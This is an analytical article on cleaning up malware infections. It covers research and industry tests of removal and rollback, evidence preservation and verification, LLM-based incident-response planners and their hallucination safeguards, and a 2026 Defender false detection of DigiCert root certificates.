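The file that triggers an alert may only have delivered the rest of the malware. *Automatic Generation of Remediation Procedures for Malware Infections* (Paleari, Martignoni and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a small invented program. The program saves its payload, the part that does the damage, under a partly random name and sets it to run whenever Windows starts. It also inserts code into a Windows system file. Then it alters the hosts file, a list that Windows checks when it looks up a web address, so that visits to Google and Citibank go to the attacker's server. Finally, it deletes the original malware file.

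A product that can detect only the original file would find nothing to delete. A better one might remove the payload and the restart setting and repair the system file, but miss the changes to the hosts file. No malicious program would be left on the machine, yet a user who typed in her bank's address would still reach the attacker's site. According to Paleari and colleagues, many commercial products of the time would have left a machine in this state.

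One surviving component can also bring back the others. If a tool deletes the payload but misses the program that downloaded it, that program can download it again. Restart settings matter too, because they let a surviving component run again after the user restarts the laptop.

Removing malware sometimes requires a repair as well. *Automatically Generating User-specific Recovery Procedures after Malware Infections* (Xu, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes four malware samples that replaced Windows programs, including Notepad and Internet Explorer, with their own files under the same names. Deleting those files removes the malware but leaves the user without the original programs, so the tool also needs clean copies.

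Cleaning the laptop doesn't revoke a stolen password either. The team has to reset the accounts clerk's passwords and end her open sessions. It also has to check other machines for unusual sign-ins, because a search for the malicious file won't find an attacker who logged in with her password.

### Working out what the malware changed

A tool can reverse only changes that have been identified, and most computers don't keep records detailed enough to show everything malware did as it infected them. Paleari and colleagues instead infected test machines with the same malware afterwards, and used what they saw to write a removal program for any computer the malware had infected.

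They ran each sample three times in each of five set-ups, using an emulator, which is software that imitates a whole computer. The emulator recorded the malware's requests to Windows. Their system then translated those requests into eight kinds of behaviour, such as creating a file and making it start automatically. It matched each behaviour across runs to find which details varied. If the payload was called "poqwz.exe" in one run and "pobxz.exe" in another, the system might produce the pattern "po", any three letters, and ".exe".

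That pattern covers 17,576 possible names. A removal program that looked only for the first name it had seen would nearly always miss the payload, while one that deleted every program in the Windows folder would remove the payload but also destroy Windows. Paleari and colleagues reduced the risk of damaging Windows by checking several clues together. For a payload that started automatically, their removal program deleted a file only if its name and contents fitted the pattern and a startup setting pointed to it. If the malware had altered a Windows system file, the program replaced the altered parts from a clean copy of Windows.

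They tested the method on more than 200 samples from about 50 malware families. For each sample, they infected 25 new set-ups, ran the removal program and compared the result with the original clean state. The programs reversed 98% of the harmful effects. Only one program removed anything it should have left alone, and it did so because its pattern was too broad.

The remediation programs removed or repaired over 99% of the most important files, such as the malware's own programs, compared with 82% for the best of three commercial products. The remediation programs did worst with legitimate Windows programs that the malware had started, because they couldn't distinguish these from ones the user had started.

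The 98% figure doesn't cover the user's own documents. The removal programs restored files from a clean copy of Windows, which doesn't contain those documents. The programs also ignored deleted files, on the assumption that malware rarely deleted parts of the system because its writers needed a working computer to make money. That was sensible in 2010, but ransomware makes money by blocking people's access to their files.

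Xu tried to improve on the method but got much lower results. Xu's system copied settings such as the time zone and language from the infected computer into the sandbox where the malware ran, then searched the infected computer for traces that matched what the sandbox had recorded. Xu tested it on a Windows 10 virtual machine that had been in ordinary use for a month. Of 894 malware samples, 741 ran successfully, and 483 of those created files. The system identified all of the created files for 137 samples and none for 191.

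The thesis reports a headline recovery rate of 51.3%. Its summary describes this as a share of the changes made by malware, but the results chapter counts a case as fully recovered if no malicious changes remain, so a sample that changed nothing counts as a success. For created files, Xu reports full recovery in 53.3% of cases, but about two-thirds of these were samples that had created no files. The thesis also gives a total of 39.0% for identified changes, which is a better measure of the system because it appears to leave such cases out.

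Much of the difficulty was that malware behaved differently on the two machines. One sample of Raccoon, a program that steals passwords and payment details, did nothing significant when Xu set the sandbox to Russian and Moscow time, but contacted its control server when the settings were American. Another sample checked for a cooling fan and a plausible processor temperature, which a virtual machine often lacks. If the harmful behaviour doesn't occur in the sandbox, the sandbox can't produce instructions for reversing it.

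Xu calls a 98% recovery rate theoretically impossible, given how many samples did more on the used machine than in the sandbox. That goes a bit too far, because Paleari and colleagues tested different malware 13 years earlier. But Xu's test was probably closer to a real office computer, and the true result may have been worse than the measured one, because the test left out some changes. When malware inserted code into another program, Xu's monitoring couldn't distinguish that program's later malicious changes from its normal ones, so the test didn't count them.

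### What independent tests found

Commercial products did much better in later tests. *Endurance Test* (2019), by the German testing company AV-TEST, covers seven security suites, each tested on 88 infections during 2018. In some cases, the testers installed the suite on a machine that was already infected. In others, they switched off an installed suite, ran the malware and switched the suite back on, to imitate malware that the product fails to recognise at first. After each clean-up, they compared the machine bit by bit with a clean reference copy.

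Products from Avast, Avira and Bitdefender each left 82 machines completely clean and six with harmless leftovers. Across all seven suites, 11 of the 616 attempts, or just under 2%, either missed the malware or left dangerous parts behind. The other five products in the test, removal tools such as rescue disks, failed in 20 of 220 attempts, or 9%. The two best tools had trouble with different malware, so AV-TEST recommends running both, one after the other.

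AV-TEST's percentage scores don't reveal some of these failures. Products earned three points for each machine they cleaned completely, two if they left only harmless parts and one if they left dangerous ones. Kaspersky's suite left dangerous parts on two machines but cleaned 84 completely, so it got the same 97.7% as Avast, which left no dangerous parts. A company choosing a product should care far more about dangerous parts on two machines than about a few harmless files.

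The year before, AV-TEST had tested nine suites on 76 infections each, and at least 15 of the 684 attempts failed in the same way. Its report *The Best after the Crash* (2018) concludes from this that the old advice to format the disk and reinstall Windows is "totally over-the-top". The figures give that view some support for ordinary malware. But both years' tests excluded ransomware, because deleting it doesn't decrypt the files, and neither included an attacker who moved on to other machines.

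Public tests of this kind seem to have become rare. AV-Comparatives, another testing organisation, also ran a yearly removal test, but the newest edition listed in its *Malware Removal Test* is from 2018. More recent tests focus on whether a product blocks an attack.

SE Labs' scoring, for example, gives a point for "complete remediation", which a product earns by stopping malware that has started running and then removing all significant traces. Between April and June 2026, SE Labs ran 100 attacks against each of six products. The products blocked between 98 and 100 of them, and SE Labs classified none as having run and then been stopped, so there was almost nothing to clean up. SE Labs deducted one point each from Trellix and Microsoft for traces left after attacks that their products eventually blocked. Blocking is much better for the customer than cleaning up afterwards, but it makes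 a perfect score very weak evidence of how well a product cleans up.

The Polish organisation AVLab does measure repair, though mainly its speed. It measures the time from when the malware reaches the machine until the product has removed it and reversed its changes. AVLab's *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.99 seconds over 334 samples, which made an average of 121 harmful changes to Windows when AVLab analysed them. On the protected machines, the products blocked most samples before they could run, so the 2.99 seconds mostly measures how quickly the products blocked malware.

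Repairs after malware had run could take far longer. In AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026), which covers January, some took tens of seconds and a few took several hundred. Avast needed more than 97 seconds in one case, during which an attacker could steal many passwords.

The latest broad public figures on how completely security products clean an infected machine seem to be about eight years old. Products may well have improved since then, but malware has changed too.

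### When rollback works

Rollback avoids part of this problem because a tool that keeps earlier versions of files can restore them without analyzing the malware. The simplest method is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the disk at one moment, but this also discards any legitimate work done since then. If the company restores Thursday's snapshot after Friday evening's attack, the accounts department loses Friday's invoices.

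A more selective tool records changes as they happen and undoes only those made by the malware. Xu compares several research systems that record activity in advance and could in theory recover everything, but they can take up a lot of storage or slow the machine down. One of them, ExecRecorder, stored 5.4 GB an hour, or about 43 GB per machine in an eight-hour day. Another, Back to the Future, had a runtime overhead of 100%, so programs took about twice as long to run. These systems also have to be installed before the infection.

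Selective rollback is still difficult when malware inserts its code into a legitimate program. If malware runs inside a spreadsheet program and the log identifies the source of each change only by program name, the tool can't separate the malware's changes from the user's. It can undo all of them and lose the user's work, or keep all of them and leave some of the damage in place.

All of these methods fail if the attacker damages the stored copies. Malware with administrator rights can often delete snapshots on the same disk. AV-TEST warns that a backup drive left connected to the computer will be encrypted along with it. An undamaged backup may still contain the malware if it was made after the intrusion began. Mandiant found that intruders in 2025 stayed hidden for a median of 14 days, and a company that kept only a week of backups would have no clean copy after an intrusion that long.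 Even a clean copy might still have the security hole that let the malware in, so the team has to patch the machine before reconnecting it.

Rollback also can't undo data theft. If an attacker has copied the customer list, he still has that copy after the company restores its own. Ransomware groups often steal files before encrypting them and threaten to publish them, so a company with excellent backups can resume work quickly and still face a ransom demand.

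### Why evidence comes before a wipe

Wiping the disk is the most thorough way to clean a single machine, but it also destroys the record of what the attacker did, which the team needs to work out what else to fix. For example, a copy of the accounts laptop's disk might show that the malware opened the browser's password store at 6:45, so the team would know to reset every password in it. If someone had wiped the laptop without copying the disk first, the team would have to either reset all of the clerk's passwords or hope that the attacker had taken none.

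A computer's memory can contain encryption keys, details of open connections and malware that was never saved as a file, all of which are lost when the machine shuts down. Stopping a process also loses some of this evidence. When nothing is destroying data, it usually makes sense to isolate the machine while it is still running, save its memory and copy the disk before wiping it. If ransomware is encrypting files, the files lost while saving the memory could matter more than the evidence.

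The repair itself can also depend on evidence. Xu's system relied on records that Windows keeps of programs that have run, and it failed immediately on 46 samples because the relevant record didn't exist. Many samples deleted logs and temporary files related to their own activity. Security software can do similar harm if it removes the malware's files before anyone has copied them.

The disk copy is useful even if the detection is wrong, because it may be the only way to recover a file that nobody backed up. Copying a large disk can take hours, so a team under pressure to get someone working again may be tempted to skip it.

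### How to check that a machine is clean

AV-TEST could compare each repaired machine with an exact reference because nobody had used the test machine for anything else. This comparison doesn't work in an office. Windows and ordinary programs constantly change files in the background, as Xu points out, so two healthy copies of the same laptop would soon differ.

A tool can instead check the parts of the machine that have a known correct state. It can compare Windows system files with Microsoft's originals and look for unfamiliar accounts, restart settings and entries in the hosts file. It should also confirm that each malicious item found in the investigation is gone. Then it can restart the machine and check whether any return.

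A scan with a second product helps if the two products make different mistakes. Ideally, the scan runs from a separate disk with its own operating system, because malware running in Windows may be able to hide from other software running there. The team should also repeat its earlier search of the rest of the network.

The weakest check is to wait and see whether the security software raises another alert. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some malware survived the clean-up, and a 30% chance that the software would detect surviving malware within a week. Out of 100 such machines, 20 are still infected, and the software raises an alert on 6 of them. The other 14 are among the 94 machines without an alert, so a week without an alert lowers the chance that a machine is infected only from 20% to about 15%.

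If the software would have detected 95% of surviving infections, the same lack of alerts would reduce the risk to about 1%. But the detection rate is probably low, because the software has already missed whatever survived. There may also be no alerts because the malware is waiting for a command, the attacker is using a stolen password somewhere else, or the malware has disabled the security software. A team can rule out the last possibility fairly easily by placing a harmless file that antivirus products are designed to flag on the machine and checking that an alert arrives.

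These estimates can help a team decide between cleaning and rebuilding. In the earlier laptop example, acting in time prevented 20 units of harm. If surviving malware would also do 20 units of harm and a rebuild would do 2, rebuilding is worthwhile when the chance that malware survives is above 10%. Cleaning would therefore be the better choice at AV-TEST's failure rate of about 2% for security suites, but a team facing a 15% risk after a quiet week would do better to rebuild.

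The risk is probably higher still if an attacker has been controlling the machine by hand. Xu notes that commands an attacker sends later don't appear when the malware runs in a sandbox, so removal instructions based on the sandbox can't cover them. The team should usually save the evidence and rebuild the machine unless it has a reliable log of what the attacker did.

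## How a language model plans a recovery

Recovery involves several steps, such as rebuilding a machine, that have to happen in the right order. Hammar and colleagues divide a recovery into six stages and have developed two methods for planning the whole sequence with a language model. The first, from August 2025, simulates the rest of the recovery before recommending each step. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) adds a rule that makes the tool abstain when its predictions are too inconsistent. Both methods produce plans for a person to review.

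### Why earlier planners needed a simulator

Much of the earlier research on planning a response used reinforcement learning, which needs a simulator for training. The simulator's builder must specify what the attacker and defender can do and how each action changes the network. The program can then face the same intrusion thousands of times, scoring higher when the network recovers sooner, until it learns which action tends to work best in each situation.

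The simulator also limits what the program can recommend, and the one in CAGE-2 has very few actions. If a simulator has no action for resetting the backup software's password, the program will never recommend doing so, even when any analyst would. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) add in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* that these simulators compress logs and alerts into a few numbers, which discards useful information in the text.

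Reinforcement learning works well inside a good simulator. Hammar and colleagues compared their 2025 method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, on two simulated incidents. The two methods had similar recovery times and failure rates. But PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training on each incident before it performed well, and a company under attack won't have a simulator of that attack to train on.

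A language model can read the logs as text and propose any action that can be described in words, so it needs neither a simulator nor a fixed list of actions. Without a list chosen by experts, however, it can also propose an action that sounds sensible but achieves nothing.

### Tracking progress through the CryptoDefense attack

The planner needs a measure of progress to tell whether an action achieves anything. Hammar and colleagues use a *recovery state*, a list of six numbers, one for each stage from containment to restoration. All six start at 0, and the recovery is complete when they all reach 1.

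The CryptoDefense case from earlier shows how this works. The infected server is on a network with two connected parts. Among many routine log entries, one alert names the ransomware and records the server contacting an outside address. The correct plan changes one number at a time:

| Action | Stage completed | State afterwards | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug the server and block traffic to the attacker's machine | Containment | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |
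| Search both parts of the network for other machines contacting that address | Assessment | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Copy the server's whole disk | Preservation | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Wipe the server and any other infected machines | Eviction | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Replace Windows XP on all the servers | Hardening | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Restore the data from a trusted backup, reconnect the server and monitor it | Restoration | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |

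In the August 2025 version of the paper, each number was either 0 or 1. The version that Hammar and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026 also allows values in between. For example, blocking some suspicious traffic might only partly contain an attack.

Nobody can observe the recovery state directly, so the language model estimates it from the logs. If the model sets eviction to 1 while a stolen password still works, the plan can reach (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) with the attacker still inside.

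The conference version also lets a team give each action its own duration. In one example, assessment and containment together take 1 minute, preservation takes 120, eviction and hardening take 25, and restoration takes 5, for a total recovery time of 151 minutes. If several tasks run at the same time, only the longest counts toward the total. When the WannaCry ransomware hit Britain's National Health Service in 2017, containment took about 8 hours, patching about 5 days and restoring services roughly a week. Hammar and colleagues estimate that doing this work in parallel cut the recovery from about two weeks to one.

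Their experiments replace durations like these with one unit of time for an ordinary action and two for an action with superfluous steps. Unplugging one server therefore counts as taking as long as replacing the operating system on every server in the company.

### What counts as a hallucinated action

Hammar and colleagues call a response planner's action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left until full recovery. The expected time, both before and after the action, is calculated assuming that the team chooses every action from that point on as well as possible. For language models in general, a hallucination usually means a plausible but false statement.

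In the CryptoDefense case, one hallucinated action would be patching a web server program that isn't installed, which would leave *T* at six. Another would be shutting down a healthy database server, which would raise *T* because someone would have to restart it.

The 2025 definition covered only actions that left the expected recovery time unchanged, so under its exact formula, shutting down the healthy database server wouldn't have counted. The 2026 definition also covers harmful actions like this one, which security teams worry about most.

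Neither definition requires the model's output to contain a false statement. A second scan that repeats the first is a hallucinated action even if the model's description of it is accurate, while an action based on a false explanation isn't hallucinated if it speeds up the recovery. The definition also ignores any harm other than lost time. Taking the payroll system offline for a day wouldn't count as hallucinated if it shortened the recovery by an hour. Hammar and colleagues note that an organisation could add penalties for lost service, but they didn't do so in their tests.

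Applying the definition exactly would require knowing what the attacker will do next, so the planner has to estimate *T*.

### How the planner looks ahead

Hammar and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-14B, a fairly small language model. It has 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with 671 billion in the full DeepSeek-R1. They trained it further on 68,000 examples of two tasks: proposing the next action and predicting the recovery state after an action.

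Only 500 of the examples came from attacks the researchers ran on a test network of 64 machines. They chose the correct answers for these by hand, then had two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, use these 500 to generate the rest.

Before planning, the tool picks out details such as vulnerability names from the logs, looks them up in a public database of threats and gives the results to the model. This helps with attacks newer than the model's training data. A model trained on data up to 2020 might respond to a flaw discovered in 2021 by isolating the machine, because its training data doesn't cover the flaw. With the database entry, it can recommend the specific fix.

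The planner then chooses each action as follows:

1. The model proposes several candidate actions. The tests used three.
2. For each candidate, the model predicts the recovery state that would follow.
3. The model continues from that state, proposing further actions and predicting their effects until all six stages are complete. It usually repeats this simulation three times for each candidate.
4. The planner averages the lengths of the simulated recoveries and selects the candidate with the shortest average.
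5. The model updates its estimate of the recovery state, and the process starts again.

Suppose the CryptoDefense server is already unplugged, and the model proposes searching the network, copying the disk or patching the missing web server program. In simulation, a recovery that starts with the search or the copy should take five actions. One that starts with the patch should take six, because the patch completes no stage. The planner therefore rejects the patch and can choose either of the others.

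This works only if the model correctly predicts the consequences of a bad action. Suppose one candidate action is to wipe the disk immediately. If the model predicts that copying a blank disk will preserve no evidence, the simulation can't complete the preservation stage, and the planner should reject the wipe. But if the model predicts that the copy will still preserve the evidence, the simulated recovery still takes five actions, so wiping first looks as good as searching the network.

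Hammar and colleagues prove that the planner will avoid hallucinated actions if at least one candidate is sound and the model's predictions are accurate enough. The required accuracy is extremely high. For example, suppose that no real or predicted recovery takes more than ten steps, and that every sound action saves at least one. The condition in the proof is then

1 > 2 × *η* × 10 × (10 + 1)

where *η* (eta) is the largest total error in the model's probabilities for the next state. This means that *η* must be below 1/220. If one next state is certain to occur, the model has to give it a probability of about 99.8%. The planner may still choose well with worse predictions, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

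Looking ahead also doesn't help if every candidate is hallucinated. If each of three candidates has an independent 40% chance of being hallucinated, all three are hallucinated 6.4% of the time. But some incidents are harder than others, so the model's errors tend to occur together. If it gets every candidate wrong in 40% of incidents and every candidate right in the rest, it fails 40% of the time no matter how many candidates it proposes.

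The measurements give this concern some support. In the August 2025 tests, the hallucination rate fell roughly in a straight line as the number of candidates rose, much more slowly than the theoretical limit did. Hammar and colleagues attribute this to running only three simulations per candidate, and they later found that running ten reduced the rate. They measured the rate on just 30 sampled actions, so by their formula, at 99% confidence, the true rate could be up to 28 percentage points higher than measured.

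### When the tool abstains

The 2025 planner always chooses one of its candidates, even when its predictions make little sense. The 2026 method adds a consistency score, and the tool acts only if the score is high enough. (Here, "acting" means adding the action to the plan.)

For each of the *N* candidates, the model predicts how much time would remain after the action. Let these predictions be *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and let *M* be their average. The consistency score is

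*λ* = exp(−(*β*/*N*) × [(*T*₁ − *M*)² + … + (*T*ₙ − *M*)²])

The sum measures how far apart the predictions are. The score is 1 when all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart, and *β* controls how quickly it falls. Hammar and colleagues used three candidates, set *β* to 0.9 and let the tool act only when the score was above 0.9.

If the predictions are 5, 5 and 6 remaining steps, their average is 5.33. The squared differences are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.44, which add up to 0.67. The score is therefore exp(−0.3 × 0.67), or about 0.82, and the tool abstains. If all three predictions are 5, the score is 1 and the tool acts.

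This threshold is so strict that, when the predictions are whole numbers, the tool acts only if all three are identical. Hammar and colleagues give an example in which the model suggests isolating a database server, blocking the attacker's address or updating the firewall, and predicts 10, 12 and 11 remaining steps, respectively. They describe these estimates as similar, but the score is only 0.55, so the tool would abstain.

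After abstaining, the tool requests feedback on the action it would otherwise have chosen. The feedback could come from an expert or from a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the network where the tool can try the action safely. The tool adds this feedback to the model's instructions, and the model proposes new candidate actions. The loop continues until the score is high enough or someone stops it.

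Hammar and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the loop eventually settles on the best action. One assumption is that the model learns from feedback as an ideal statistician would, which is a demanding requirement for any language model. The limit they prove on losses during learning also grows with the number of possible actions. They plotted this limit for 10 actions, but a model that can write any action in words has far more options.

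The score doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct, or even whether the candidates agree. Three different actions can have the same predicted recovery time, and three versions of the same mistake will probably have similar times.

The score can also prevent the tool from acting on a good choice. Suppose one candidate action is excellent and the other two are useless, and the model correctly predicts 4, 6 and 6 remaining steps. Looking ahead has identified the best action, but the score is only 0.45, so the tool abstains.

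At this threshold, the tool acts only when the candidate actions perform almost equally well in simulation. Looking ahead then mainly helps it choose which action to ask about when it abstains. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for safety if feedback is easy to get, but during a ransomware attack at night, an expert's answer could take longer than the attack.

### What the 5% guarantee covers

Hammar and colleagues set the threshold using 100 sets of candidate actions. They confirmed by hand that the action the tool would have selected from each set was hallucinated. They then calculated each set's consistency score and chose a threshold that few of the scores exceeded. For a 5% limit, their formula uses the 96th-lowest score.

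The resulting guarantee is that *if* the selected action is hallucinated, the tool has at most a 5% chance of acting on it. The paper describes this as a 5% limit on the hallucination probability, but the guarantee doesn't establish that at most 5% of the actions in a plan are hallucinated.

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 selections and acts on exactly 5% of the hallucinated ones. The share of its actions that are hallucinated also depends on how often the model selects badly, and on how often the tool acts on a sound selection:

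| Hallucinated selections | Of these, the tool acts on | Sound selections | Of these, the tool acts on | Share of actions that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 940 | 846 | 0.4% |
| 300 | 15 | 700 | 350 | 4% |
| 600 | 30 | 400 | 40 | 43% |

All three tools satisfy the guarantee. The frequency of hallucinations matters here, just as the rarity of malware matters for a detector's precision. A team would have to check a sample of the tool's recommended actions to find out how many are hallucinated.

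The guarantee also applies to only one set of candidates at a time, while the tool may try repeatedly. If the model selected a hallucinated action in each of eight attempts, and each action had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 34%. Useful feedback should lower that risk. But it also changes the model's instructions, so the new candidates no longer come from the same distribution as the 100 calibration sets, and the proof requires that they do.

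A company's own network can break that requirement too. If its systems and attacks differ from the calibration examples, the true rate could be well above 5%. Even without such differences, 100 examples is a small sample. The 5% is an average over all possible calibration sets of that size, and about one in ten of them would give a true rate above 8%.

The formula needs more hallucinated examples for stricter limits, with at least 19 for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, it makes the tool abstain every time. A company that wanted a 0.1% limit for its critical servers would have to find and check nearly a thousand such examples first.

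### What the tests found

Hammar and colleagues tested the 2025 method on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, along with five false alarms. They compared it with three much larger models that had no special training for this work. The table gives the average recovery time in the units described earlier, so lower is better:

| Dataset | 2025 method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
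|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 19.51 | 18.42 | 14.39 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 13.08 | 12.71 | 13.34 |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 | 19.09 | 19.19 |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 | 18.90 | 21.42 |
| Average | 13.46 | 16.21 | 17.28 | 17.09 |

On average, the 2025 method needed 17% less time than Gemini, the next best model. The "up to 22%" in the paper's abstract matches the comparison with o3. The method also failed to recover slightly less often, at 3.0% compared with 3.3% for Gemini.

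The advantage varies a lot between datasets. On the first two, the best of the larger models was about as good as the 2025 method, and o3 was very slightly better on CIC-IDS-2017. The method had a large lead over all three larger models only on CSLE-IDS-2024, which Hammar helped create. That dataset includes the SambaCry and Shellshock attacks, which Hammar and colleagues also ran on their own network to produce training examples. The method may therefore have done better there partly because it was trained on examples of the same attacks.

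The extra training reduces the method's recovery time the most. Removing it raised the average from 13.46 to 25.68, while removing the ability to look ahead raised it to 20.87 and removing the database search raised it only to 14.68.

For the 2026 method, Hammar and colleagues report an average of 12.02 on the 25 incidents, compared with the same 16.21 for Gemini. When they removed both looking ahead and learning from feedback, the average rose to 21. Abstention reduced the hallucination probability from 0.06 to 0.02, but the probability should have fallen to about 0.003 if the tool had acted on only 5% of hallucinated selections. The paper doesn't discuss this gap. The test incidents may have differed from the calibration examples, or the tool may have accepted some hallucinated actions on later attempts.

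The tool requested feedback an average of 2.24 times, presumably per incident, and about half of these requests (1.13) were unnecessary. A couple of requests per incident would be tolerable, but they could become a burden for a team that handles dozens of incidents a day.

The feedback also makes the comparison with Gemini less fair. When the 2026 tool abstained, it received an explanation of why its preferred action would or wouldn't work. Hammar and colleagues don't describe giving the larger models similar help. Gemini might also produce a shorter plan if a person corrected two of its mistakes.

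### Limits of the test

The datasets contain attack logs but no recovery plans, so Hammar and colleagues wrote the reference plans themselves, using the recorded details of each attack and following standard response procedures. This is a sensible way to begin, but it means treating their own judgement as the correct answer, when another expert might prefer a different plan that is just as good.

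Hammar and colleagues conclude that the extra training mainly helped the small model follow the style of its training examples. In a separate test on 500 examples held out from training, the model scored 0.93 out of 1 for choosing the right *type* of action before the extra training and 0.97 afterwards. Its accuracy in matching the reference action rose much more, from 0.16 to 0.89. The larger models never received this training, so some of their apparent inefficiency may be a difference in style.

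Even the best plans seem to have been much longer than necessary. The 2026 method averaged 12 units of time, whereas Gao and colleagues, who used the same four datasets, say most of the recovery sequences are short, typically five actions.

Another set of figures in the 2025 paper suggests the same thing. Hammar and colleagues report that 8.4% of their method's actions were ineffective, compared with 11.12% for Gemini. But for all four models, on every dataset, the reported percentage is almost exactly five less than the recovery time. That would be a strange coincidence if the figures were really percentages, but it would make sense if they were units of wasted time and a typical perfect plan took five units. If so, well over half of the time in the average plan was wasted.

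Counting each step as one unit of time also hides the differences that a company would care about most. A plan with eight quick commands scores worse than one with six steps that each take a day. Time spent waiting for feedback doesn't appear to count.

None of the recommended actions ran on a company's live network. Hammar and colleagues left testing in a working SOC for later because it would involve sensitive data and other researchers couldn't repeat it. The logs come from real attack techniques, which makes them more useful than invented ones. But researchers can't learn from a recorded log whether a firewall change would also block the company's online shop, or whether the attacker would notice the response and move to another server.

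The reported results also don't separate out the five false alarms. The best response to a false alarm is usually to leave the machine alone, but language models may be too quick to contain healthy machines. A low average recovery time for real attacks doesn't show whether the planner can recognise when no recovery is needed.

Finally, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all date from 2025, and newer models may plan much better without any special training. The tests are good evidence that simulating an action's consequences helped a small model plan better, but much weaker evidence that a company should choose this small model over the best general one available in late 2026.

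### Checking predictions against new alerts

Feedback from experts and digital twins can correct the 2026 planner, but only when it abstains. If its predictions agree but are all wrong, it proceeds without correction. Gao and colleagues designed an agent that also compares its predictions with the alerts that arrive after each action.

The agent first guesses the attacker's tactics from the logs. It then plans much as the 2025 method does, but also predicts the type and priority of the next alerts. For example, if it guesses that malware on one server is sending out stolen data, it might predict that isolating that server will stop the alerts about outgoing traffic. If the alerts continue, the attacker may have a second route out of the network.

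When the real alerts differ substantially from the predicted ones, the agent sends both to GPT-5.2, a larger model from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 chooses a more likely explanation from a list of possible tactics, and the agent plans again using that explanation. This should make a wrong initial assumption less likely to spoil the whole plan.

The agent predicted all six parts of the next recovery state correctly in 98% of 17,600 test examples. These examples came from the same collection as its training data, which other language models had mostly generated, so the agent may be less accurate on a real network.

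Alerts were harder to predict. The F1 score was 0.86 for the most common combination of attack tactics but only 0.57 for normal activity. Gao and colleagues explain that alerts during normal activity are false alarms and follow no pattern. This is a serious weakness in the design, because when there is no attack, the agent's predictions will often fail and it may respond by looking for a different attack.

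The simulations also leave out mistakes that undo earlier progress, which matter in practice. The instructions for predicting the recovery state allow each stage to change from incomplete to complete, but never back. If an action reconnects an infected server too early, the attack therefore stays contained in the simulation.

Gao and colleagues report recovery times up to 23% shorter than those of the same three 2025 models. They used GPT-5.2 to judge which actions were superfluous. Because GPT-5.2 had also helped the agent revise its explanations, its judgments may have been biased towards plans based on its own suggestions. They didn't compare the agent with GPT-5.2 itself, which would have been a more demanding test.

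Removing the comparison with new alerts made the results only modestly worse. Gao and colleagues suspect that the test plans were too short for the comparison to make much difference. Another likely reason is that the logs were recordings, which stay the same whatever the agent recommends. On a live network, isolating a server changes which alerts appear next. The agent's main advantage may therefore be larger than the test could measure, though nobody has shown that yet.

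A more immediate problem is that the agent is slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took an average of 20 minutes to write a five-action plan, and Gao and colleagues expect planning for larger networks to take longer. Twenty minutes is most of the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported, so for fast-moving malware it would make more sense to have a simple rule isolate the infected machine immediately while the agent plans the rest of the recovery.

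## When a false detection is acted on across many machines

A rule that isolates or cleans machines within seconds will sometimes hit a healthy one. If a company wrote the rule for its own network, the damage is usually limited to that network. But security vendors send the same detection updates to millions of computers, and one bad update can make them all remove the same harmless item. In spring 2026, Microsoft Defender did this with two certificates that Windows uses to decide which websites and programs to trust.

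### What a root certificate does

DigiCert is a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites and software makers. A software maker buys a code-signing certificate from DigiCert and uses the matching secret key to sign its programs. DigiCert signs that certificate with an intermediate certificate, which it has in turn signed with a *root certificate*.

Windows checks this chain from the program up to the root. The root has no certificate above it, so Windows trusts it only because it is in the *trust store*, a list of roots kept on the computer. If the root disappears from the list, Windows no longer has a basis for trusting anything below it, including programs it accepted a minute earlier.

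The two roots Defender flagged were DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert certificates as malware* says that Windows uses them to check secure web connections, signed software and connections between programs. It also says that some administrators spent hours tracing service failures before finding the cause. Steve Gibson of GRC, a software company whose own programs depend on one of the two roots, said on his podcast that removing them instantly made every program signed with a DigiCert certificate untrusted.

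That claim is probably too strong. DigiCert has other roots, and Windows can often download a missing one from Microsoft when needed. A program with an untrusted signature usually still runs after a warning, unless company policy blocks it. The harm would have been worst on tightly controlled business machines, where software often refuses to run or connect without a valid certificate.

### The stolen certificates behind the update

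Microsoft was reacting to a real crime. An attacker sent DigiCert's support staff malware disguised as a customer's screenshot. According to DigiCert's incident report, as quoted by Gibson, security software blocked four attempts, but a fifth infected an analyst's computer on 2 April. DigiCert contained the infection the next day and concluded that the incident was over.

On 4 April, the attacker used the same trick to infect another analyst's computer, which had no EDR software. DigiCert hadn't checked whether every employee the attacker had contacted was running EDR, so it didn't discover this infection until 14 April, after an outside report led it to investigate further. NIST warns about this sort of incomplete assessment.

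In those ten days, the attacker obtained codes that let him collect code-signing certificates ordered by other companies, including Lenovo and Kingston. Criminals then used some of the certificates to sign malware called Zhong Stealer. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. The company had tied 27 to the attacker, and revoked the rest as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them. SecurityWeek reports that DigiCert had finished the revocations by 17 April.

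Nobody had stolen the root certificates' private keys, so there was no reason to distrust the roots. Removing them was like a border agency rejecting nearly everyone from a country because 60 of its passports had been wrongly issued.

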